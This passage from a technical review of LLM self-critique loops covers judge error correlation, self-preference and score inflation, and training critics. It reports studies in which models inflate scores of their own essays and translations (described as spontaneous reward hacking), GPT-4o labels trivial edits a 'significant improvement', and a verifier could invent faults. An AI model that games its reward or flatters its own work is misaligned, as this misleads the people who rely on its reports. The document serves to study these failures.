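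Repair exceeded damage in one case, when Gemini rewrote whole files that were incorrect at the start. The gap of 2.8 points is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. At temperature 0.7, the damage rate was higher than the repair rate in all eight comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file helps a model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a patch may require another patch elsewhere. Patching also led to more and longer cycles. In one two-step cycle, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back. It gave a technical reason both times, but each time it criticized the formula that was not then in the program. Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect versions.

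A fixed point didn't always mean that the critic found nothing to fix, either. The code also stayed the same when the model reported a bug but replaced the passage with an identical one, or tried to replace a passage that did not exist. A developer who checked only whether the code had stopped changing would count these failures as successful convergence.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of the false alarms inside Qwen. They averaged its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, over programs it confidently judged buggy, then subtracted the average for programs it confidently judged bug-free to get a "buggy code" direction. Subtracting this direction while the model worked stopped the edits, so the model preserved every correct program but repaired none of the incorrect ones. Adding it caused a little more editing, but the model also began trying to replace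 code that wasn't there.

The researchers built the direction from the model's own verdicts, so it represents the model's judgment that a bug is present. Moving along it makes the critic more or less likely to report a bug but no better at telling good code from bad, much like adding a constant to a thermometer's reading.

Both models are small and were already old at the time of the study. Current leading models may have far better rates, particularly if they know what the program is supposed to do. The experiment shows that the loop can settle even when the critic keeps reporting faults in correct code.

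### A single outside check

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025), an independent researcher, tested how one piece of outside information affects such a loop. He ran 144 sequences of ten rounds with three inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half the sequences received no outside information. The other half received one check in the third round, such as a calculation or factual verification, and then returned to self-critique.

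Without the check, the average edit distance between versions fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. By then, Claude 3 Haiku's average was only 0.023, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's was still 0.167. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly. With the check, the edit distance rose from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth.

DeVilling takes this increase as a sign that outside contact restores progress, but the increase is only in how much the text changed. The paper reports no gain in accuracy from the check. Almost any new material in the prompt might have caused a similar increase, and the experiment did not test an irrelevant or false addition for comparison. Experiments in which test results guide the repairs are better evidence of what outside information can do.

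DeVilling also describes the decline in change as a structural limit on self-correction, but the model's instructions were to improve its answer without adding new information, which favours small edits. Only 9 of the 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini sequences met the main criterion for a plateau. More fundamentally, a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, so a falling edit distance can mean either success or failure.

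Developers can use edit distance to see when further rounds change little of the text, and save money by stopping there. But settling shows only that the loop is stable, not that the text is correct.

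## How far the model's judgement shares the errors it checks

To repair a wrong draft, a self-critique loop needs a critic that notices the error and a reviser that can fix it. If lucky repairs like the one in the party-bag problem are rare, then

ECR ≈ (share of errors noticed) × (share of noticed errors repaired)

If a critic detects 30% of the errors, the ECR will be about 30% or lower, however good the reviser is. Some misses are random, so checking the same draft again may catch those errors. Others recur every time, often because the critic goes wrong for the same reason as the writer.

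### Noise and shared error

Suppose that a critic scores one draft N times. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have correlation r. The error then has a part that is the same every time, with variance r·σ², and a fresh part with variance (1 − r)·σ². Averaging leaves the first part alone and divides the variance of the second by N:

variance of the average's error = σ²·(r + (1 − r)/N)

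This is the earlier formula for correlated estimates with its two parts written separately. With r = 0.5, ten judgements again leave 55% of the variance, and no number of judgements leaves less than 50%. Dividing 1 by the bracket gives the number of independent judgements that the N correlated ones are equivalent to. With r = 0.5, ten judgements are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the limit as N grows is 1/r, or 2.

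Any constant bias adds to this. If a critic gives every draft two points too many, the correlation r is unaffected, because it measures how errors vary around their average. No amount of averaging removes the extra two points either.

Language models are fairly noisy judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgement 50 times and found that, on average, 14% of verdicts on which of two answers was better flipped. A majority vote over 11 trials would cut the unreliable outcomes in a 100-question test from about 14 to 5. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found two, both in commercial use, that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt.

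Measuring r requires outside labels. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on comparisons that people had already labelled. On a test designed to mislead judges, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of the majority vote's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they treated the votes as independent, compared with 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

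Using different models helps more, though much less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a simulation with independent votes reached about 94%.

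Models may make the same errors partly because some items are hard for all of them. Kohli's simulation allowed for three levels of difficulty, based on how much the annotators disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the gap. Ten levels explained 13.5%. Human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard, though, so difficulty could still explain some of the remaining correlation.

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, but individually they were right only 63% of the time.

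| Judges | Number | Error correlation r | Error variance left after averaging | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, sampled repeatedly | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 96–98% | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, sampled repeatedly | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 73–76% | 1.3–1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 71% | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 46% | 2.2 |
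| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 29% | 3.5 |

The table compares each panel with its own members, so it doesn't show which panel is best. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones. This mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Adding weak judges increased the panel's independence but lowered its average quality.

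It is also unclear how much a developer gains by choosing a critic from another company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that, among leading models, the correlation was almost the same between Google's Gemini judges (0.40) as between judges from different providers (0.42).

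### When the critic wrote the draft

The panels mostly judged text that other systems had written. In a self-critique loop, the model checks its own draft, and any error in that draft is one the model missed when writing it.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and the prompt contained no earlier conversation. The analysis allowed for some judges accepting almost anything and some models writing more convincing errors. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the answer was its own.

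Among models that solve problems well, this effect can cancel most of the benefit of checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that stronger solvers were more likely to pass wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to pass wrong solutions from other families. For reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek, checking by a model from another family brought the largest gains, and self-checking brought almost none. The paper's suggested explanation is that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check adds little.

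A critic can catch a much smaller share of errors on its second check than on its first, because most of the errors left are ones it can't recognise. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong drafts contain errors the critic can recognise, and that each check catches 80% of those that remain. The first check catches 48 drafts. The second faces 12 drafts with recognisable errors and 40 with errors the critic never recognises, so it catches about 10 of 52, or 18%. If the model already made the first check silently while writing, a developer who tests only the loop's critic will measure a catch rate of 18%.

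Much of the early evidence doesn't support the claim that a model favours its own output because it is its own, although researchers have often described such results as self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then substituted another model's equally poor answer, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

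In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. For example, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time on a reading test, but voted for other models' wrong answers even more often.

Some real self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the difference was about zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. Other language models decided which answers were better, so these figures also depend on their judgement.

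*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that judge models favoured their own output in a way that familiar wording could not explain. On programming tasks, this preference was strong when judges correctly recognised their own output. Detailed grading criteria did not remove the preference.

A critic may miss an error because it favours its own work or because the question is too hard for it. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote the answer or using another critic can help with self-preference, but a second critic that finds the same question hard will probably miss the same error.

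Labelling who wrote a text can bias a model's judgement of it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the source was hidden, the judges showed no reliable preference for their own text, once the analysis excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad. But all ten gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "own" text, while GPT-5.5 lowered them for "other" text.

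### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also know enough to correct an error and still leave it in place. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered. In one example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3, which the model corrected in the user's message but not in its own reply.

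Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 28% when the error is in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model of the time, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

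Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 4.5% of cases without "Wait" and 79.3% with it, close to the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning on. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

Training data explains much of the difference. Chat assistants are usually trained on examples that contain hardly any corrections, whereas reasoning models learn from worked solutions that are full of them. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 such solutions, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

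These figures overstate how much a prompt can recover in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui presented models' own errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. Every test item contained an error, so the experiment shows how "Wait" affects the ECR but not the EIR. A prompt that makes a model reconsider everything could also introduce errors into correct answers, as "find problems" did in the early experiments.

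d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied complete problems, including ones that the model had got right. In over a million solutions, mostly by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a spontaneous change of approach occurred in only 6.3% and usually went with lower accuracy. But a request to reconsider did help when the model was uncertain, which they judged from how widely it spread its probability over possible next words. Accuracy on 500 competition problems rose by 8.4 points. The authors trained and tested only small models, but the result suggests that it matters when a loop asks for a second look.

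Unlike Tsui's first condition, a self-critique loop explicitly asks for a review, and that request may work somewhat like "Wait". But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that the position of the draft can still affect the verdict. They had models write repairs for real software and rate whether each repair was correct, then ran the software's tests. The models saw the same repair either in the user's message in a new conversation or in their own part of the conversation.

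When the model rated repairs in a new conversation, it scored a working repair above a failing one in 99% of random pairings. This fell to 92% when it rated a repair from its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in one reply. Ratings rose most for failing repairs, so the model became worse at catching the repairs that a critique loop should reject. More reasoning did not reliably remove the effect.

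Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias, which seems to conflict with the study of labels. The studies used different tasks and models, and a label may affect a model's judgement more where quality is a matter of taste.

A developer can easily avoid this part of the problem by showing the draft to the critic in a new conversation. Self-Refine gives its critic only the task and the current draft, whereas the yogurt example kept the answer in the conversation. But a new conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the model's knowledge, as the medical experiment shows.

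### Rising scores without rising quality

When a loop relies on such a critic for many rounds, the critic's scores can improve much more than the text does. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this in six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote texts using lists of required words, and solved mathematics problems.

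Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average of the model's own score minus the true score. Because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, they also measure distance skewness, which for errors x₁, x₂ and so on is

1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

with both sums over all pairs, including each error paired with itself. It is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when they all have the same non-zero value. Suppose a critic overrates three drafts by 1 point and underrates a fourth by 3. The average error is zero, but the sums are 24 and 36, so the skewness is 1/3. The critic is too generous most of the time.

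Translation scores ranged from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). Most of the "true" scores came from an automatic comparison with reference translations, and a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations per model before the loop and after ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias before the loop | Self-bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
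| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, so the growing bias came from the models' rising scores. In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Two rounds later, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the translation still mentioned rats. GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

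The translations did become more fluent by a separate automatic measure. The critic may have scored fluency as accuracy, like a sensor whose error depends on what it measures. Output can also improve while the model's bias grows. In the word-list task, GPT-3.5 raised the share of texts that used every required word from about 2% to 20% in five rounds, but its own estimate rose much faster.

Part of the increase comes from selection, because the loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher. Suppose an unbiased critic's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it scores ten equally good drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without revision. When LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, chose the translation it scored highest out of 32 instead of producing only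 one, its self-bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that did well on a test. When the loop used the same 16 test items every time, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the loop's log, the inflated score would have looked like progress.

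Scoring the winning draft again can separate noise from shared error. In the example with ten drafts, a second score from the same critic still contains the shared error. If the errors follow a bell curve, this shared part is on average a fraction r of the inflation. About 1.5 of the 3 points remain when r = 0.5, and almost all of them remain when r = 0.95, where only an outside measurement would reveal the inflation.

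Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found score inflation in a loop that accepted every revision. Either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 both scored and revised 23 college application essays for five rounds. Three human annotators then scored each version from 1 to 10 using the same written criteria. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The annotators saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

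The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the problem. A second GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and editor saw different numbers of earlier versions, although 23 essays are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In the translation experiments, the critic's bias grew even though it never saw the whole history. Removing the history may not be enough if the loop also selects by its own score.

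*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found that repeated refinement improved literary translations, with the largest gains in the first one or two rounds. However, a language model scored the translations, so the result does not show that readers would agree. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a model that kept revising its own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass. Seeing a different model's answer sometimes led to a larger first change, but not to lasting improvement.

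In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), crop scientists rated a model's advice for rice farmers, which the model had refined over ten rounds. The average score rose from 3.68 to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64. Ratings from language models also rose and then fell, so a model's judgement can reveal a decline.

A model's own description of its changes is less useful. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote its own instructions about a hundred times. GPT-4o labelled one typical revision a "significant improvement", though it had mostly replaced adjectives and section headings.

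### Detection and repair

The experiments on scores don't show which factor in the ECR is weaker. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured detection and repair on the same failures. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, such as playing arcade games, managing an online service's capacity and compiling reports. For many of the programs, the agents also wrote checks meant to raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half its original performance.

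The agents' checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five tasks. The miss rate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ranged from 52% in Seaquest, an arcade game, to 89% in AppWorld, where programs compile reports from simulated apps. The checks caught every failure in the fifth task, a survival game, but there were only eight.

The researchers then called Codex back without telling it what had changed. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, 37 of 37 in managing the online service and 55 of 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. If only programs with checks count, Codex's checks missed 48%, 64% and 89% of all failures in the three tasks even though Codex could repair them.

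This places the main fault in detection, at least for a capable agent. But Codex could run its program in the changed environment before revising it, which gave it outside measurements. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could repair a text using only its own judgement.

Many checks did not examine the data that would have revealed the failure. When Cao and colleagues added checks on 32 randomly chosen relations among the recorded variables, most of the misses disappeared. In control terms, the failures lay in an unobservable direction until the extra checks added rows to the matrix C.

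The instructions also mattered. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back only if a program raised an alarm, its new programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and none in AppWorld instead of 95%. False alarms on programs that still worked rose only from 11% to 12% in Seaquest and from 0% to 9% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same information still missed 84–100% of failures.

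A better repairer would have helped little. When the researchers replayed deployments, a timely alarm recovered most of the lost performance, while a perfect repairer that waited for the program's own checks recovered almost none. Weaker models can also be limited by their ability to make repairs. When managing the online service, the open models Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B often failed to fix the program even after the researchers had called them back.

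## Why the model's judgement is not a fixed sensor

A self-critique loop can sometimes improve an answer without new evidence, whereas a boat's crew with a broken range finder can't recover its position by thinking harder. In the party-bag problem, GPT-3.5 replaced a wrong answer with the right one using only the question and its own draft. A thermometer usually has much the same bias in every reading, but a critique is computed, and its accuracy depends on how much the model computes, whether the task is easier to check than to do, the prompt, and the model's training.

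### What more computation can add

Information theory has a result that seems to rule out such improvement. Let X be the truth about some question, M everything the model has to go on (its weights and the prompt), and D a critique that the model computes from M, perhaps with some random choices. The truth can affect the critique only through M, so the three form a chain, X → M → D. The data processing inequality then gives

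I(X; D) ≤ I(X; M)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The limit is the same for one round or a thousand. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the same inequality to models that learn from their own output, and notes that outside data or a check against the truth escapes it by adding a second route from X.

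The inequality does rule out gaining information that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. Suppose a draft gives the day of the year on which a village library opened, and neither source contains any trace of the date. If all 365 days are equally plausible, the critic lacks the roughly 8.5 bits needed to identify the right one, and even a hundred rounds of reconsideration would only produce more guesses.

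Multiplication is different, because the question 47 × 86 already determines the answer. If the draft gives 3,942, the critic can calculate the product another way, as 50 × 86 − 3 × 86 = 4,300 − 258 = 4,042, and see that the results differ. It can also detect the error without calculating the product. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Since 47 leaves 2 and 86 leaves 5, their product must leave the same remainder as 2 × 5 = 10, which is 1, but 3,942 leaves 0.

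Mutual information treats the answer as known from the start, because it ignores the cost of working it out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an intercepted message in code. An enemy with unlimited computing power could decode it, so the coded text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. A real reader can predict almost nothing from it until someone decodes it. They therefore define usable information as

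I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of prediction methods that the reader can run within its computational limits. H_V is the lowest average surprise that any of them achieves, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the method gave to the true outcome. Suppose a model has no time to calculate and gives each of four possible products a probability of 25%, so its surprise is 2 bits. If it writes out the calculation and then gives the right product 95%, its surprise falls to 0.07 bits. The written steps have added about 1.9 bits of usable information without changing the mutual information.

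Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without learning from human games. The rules are short and fully determine which moves are best, yet the program learned a great deal by playing itself. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement, but it also says that extra computation can improve access to information, though never beyond the total in the inputs.

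The Kalman filter gained nothing from its own output because, when the system is linear and the noise follows a bell curve, its estimate already uses all the information in the readings. A model's first draft, by contrast, often leaves part of the prompt and of the model's own knowledge unused.

A critic can catch some factual errors in the same way. If a draft has the library opening in 1912 and burning down in 1908, at least one date is wrong. But the contradiction doesn't show which one, and the reviser may make the draft consistent by changing the correct date. The inequality also works against a loop that discards material, such as the comments that GPT-5.1 deleted from the Java files.

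### When checking is easier than producing

More computation helps only if the critic's verdict separates good drafts from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this as the generation–verification gap. A model writes many answers and then judges each of them, and the gap is the accuracy of the answers it favours minus the accuracy of all its answers. For a critic that simply accepts or rejects, suppose a share p of the answers to a question is correct, and the critic accepts a share s of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

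gap = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f) − p

If 60% of the model's answers are correct (p), and the critic accepts 5/6 of the correct answers (s) and 1/4 of the wrong ones (f), then 83% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap is zero when s = f, because the critic then accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero when the model always writes the same answer, because the critic has no alternatives to choose from. The gap is negative when the critic accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

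Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models not trained as chat assistants. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, but its gap was below 0.3 points, and no smaller Qwen-2 model had a gap of even 1 point. They suggest that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking adds little.

The results on small sudoku puzzles were more surprising. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of them, and 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were correct. The smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero, although checking a filled-in grid is trivial for a computer. Many of these small models could usefully check school mathematics, and their training data probably included examples of people doing so. A particular model may therefore be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle.

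The gap also grew when a stronger model checked the answers and shrank when a stronger model wrote them, leaving errors that were harder to spot. When the 72-billion-parameter model was the critic, three methods of questioning it gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, but keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65 points. Some of the critic's errors evidently came from how it was questioned, and other methods exposed them.

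More recently, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 could recognise the final scores of basketball games more reliably than it could recall them. When asked about games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When shown scores for these games, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

To find the source of this gap, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. With too little exposure, the models could neither recognise nor state a fact. With more, they could recognise it but not state it, and with enough, most could do both. This may partly explain the disagreement with Song and colleagues, whose trivia questions could have fallen largely outside that middle range. The source of the wrong answers probably matters too. In the basketball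 test, the researchers altered the scores, whereas a self-critique loop has to reject answers that were plausible enough for the model itself to write. The 88% is therefore probably too high for a loop.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model could improve without new information. They accept the data processing inequality and argue that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to reach by writing an answer from left to right. Self-improvement, in their account, moves the model towards the answers that it would itself rate most highly. They call this sharpening:

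sharpened answer ≈ the y that maximises r(y | x)

Here x is the question and r is the model's own score for the answer y. In the theory, r is usually the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, but it could be a written judgement.

A two-word answer shows why the best-rated answer can be hard to find. Suppose the model gives the first word A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The most likely second word has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Choosing the most likely word each time produces an answer that begins with A and has a probability of 0.24, but the best answer that begins with B has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers have too many alternatives to try, and finding the most likely one is computationally intractable in the worst case.

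Huang, Block and colleagues tested a low-compute approximation. They sampled 50 answers from a model and kept the one the model assigned the highest probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat choosing the most likely word at each step.

Sharpening works only if the model sometimes writes the right answer. If the model writes it once in 100 attempts, 50 samples include it about 39% of the time. If the model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, 50 samples include it 0.5% of the time, and otherwise even a perfect critic has no right answer to pick. Huang, Block and colleagues call this requirement coverage. They also prove that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can reduce the need for coverage by exploring answers that the original model seldom writes.

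The model's score must also track quality. Repeated paraphrasing raised the probability that models assigned to their own sentences without making the sentences any truer, so the same mechanism can entrench a wrong answer. Sharpening also stops once the model already produces the answer it scores highest. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on accepted answers. On this account, a closed loop naturally ends in a plateau, at a level set by the model's existing knowledge.

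### A bias that moves with the prompt and the text

Unlike a thermometer's bias, a model's judgement can depend on how the request is worded. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking for a revision in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. The first is Self-Refine. In the second, Self-Thought, the model writes down the task's variables and constraints, then solves it again with this summary and its draft in view. The table converts the paper's results into the two rates.

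| Model and method | Before | After one round | EIR | ECR | Implied end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Refine | 38.8% | 25.5% | 63% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Thought | 38.8% | 87.8% | 5% | 83% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Refine | 84.7% | 52.0% | 45% | 33% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Thought | 84.7% | 85.7% | 13% | 80% | 86% |

Changing the method raised GPT-4o-mini's implied end point from 22% to 94%, with the same weights. Some of this gain may come from a better way to solve the puzzle, in which case the summary could have improved the first answer too. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained only a point with Self-Thought but still lost 32.7 points with Self-Refine.

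The same model can also revise its answers rarely in one task and almost always in another. Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on word games. In Hangman, it changed 2.1% of its moves on a second look. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words, it changed 98.7% of its clues, so its decision to change a clue gave little information about that clue's quality. Its average score in Codenames fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

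The amount of reasoning can also shift the bias. When Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of OpenAI's models, the models became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. For Google's Gemini 3 models, more reasoning reduced the tendency to agree. It did not improve overall accuracy much in either family.

Within one loop, the prompt may stay the same while the draft and the conversation change, so the bias can move in either direction from round to round. GPT-4 rated its own translations more generously over ten rounds, while SanSi's trained model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones as its loops went on.

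Because the model's bias changes with the prompt, a developer can easily intervene by changing the prompt. If GPT-4o-mini went through one round of Self-Refine and then one of Self-Thought, and the rates in the table carried over, accuracy would fall from 39% to 26% and then rise to 86%. Adjusting a thermostat's dial could not produce a similar recovery in a room with a bad thermometer. But the developer must know which prompt has the better rates, and that knowledge came from an answer key.

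### Training the critic

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as questions whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately. They also found that training on large amounts of correction data could make self-correction work.

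Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* how easily training a model to correct itself can go wrong. Before this training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. Training it to imitate successful corrections made it spoil even more correct answers. When they added examples in which a correct answer stays unchanged, the model spoiled few correct answers, but the second attempt raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. They trained another version on wrong answers paired with right ones, along with examples of unchanged correct answers, and its second attempt did not change accuracy.

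Part of the problem was that training changed the errors in the model's drafts. As training went on, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of old drafts but worse at repairing its own new ones. In control terms, the sensor was calibrated for a process that had since changed.

The SCoRe method used reinforcement learning on drafts the model produced during training. If the model were rewarded only for a correct final answer, it could learn to improve its first attempt and change nothing in the second. SCoRe's first stage therefore trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage trained both attempts and added a reward for improvement from the first to the second. On MATH, self-correction lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4.

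The model trained with SCoRe corrected itself at test time without outside help, but during training a program checked its answers against an answer key. Engineers similarly calibrate a thermometer against a reference before installing it where no reference is available. The model's calibration can last a long time, provided that new drafts resemble those used in training.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to verify proofs, because a proof has no final number to check against an answer key. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete). The verifier listed the faults in a proof and scored it, and received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

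This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score but invent the faults. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second critic on those grades to check whether the reported faults existed. After they added this critic's score to the reward, its average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

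They then turned to the model that writes proofs. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They trained it with the reward

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the writer's score for its own proof, and m the quality of its self-assessment. (A response in the wrong format earns nothing.) A writer that calls a fatally flawed proof perfect gets 0. If it identifies the flaws accurately, it gets 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

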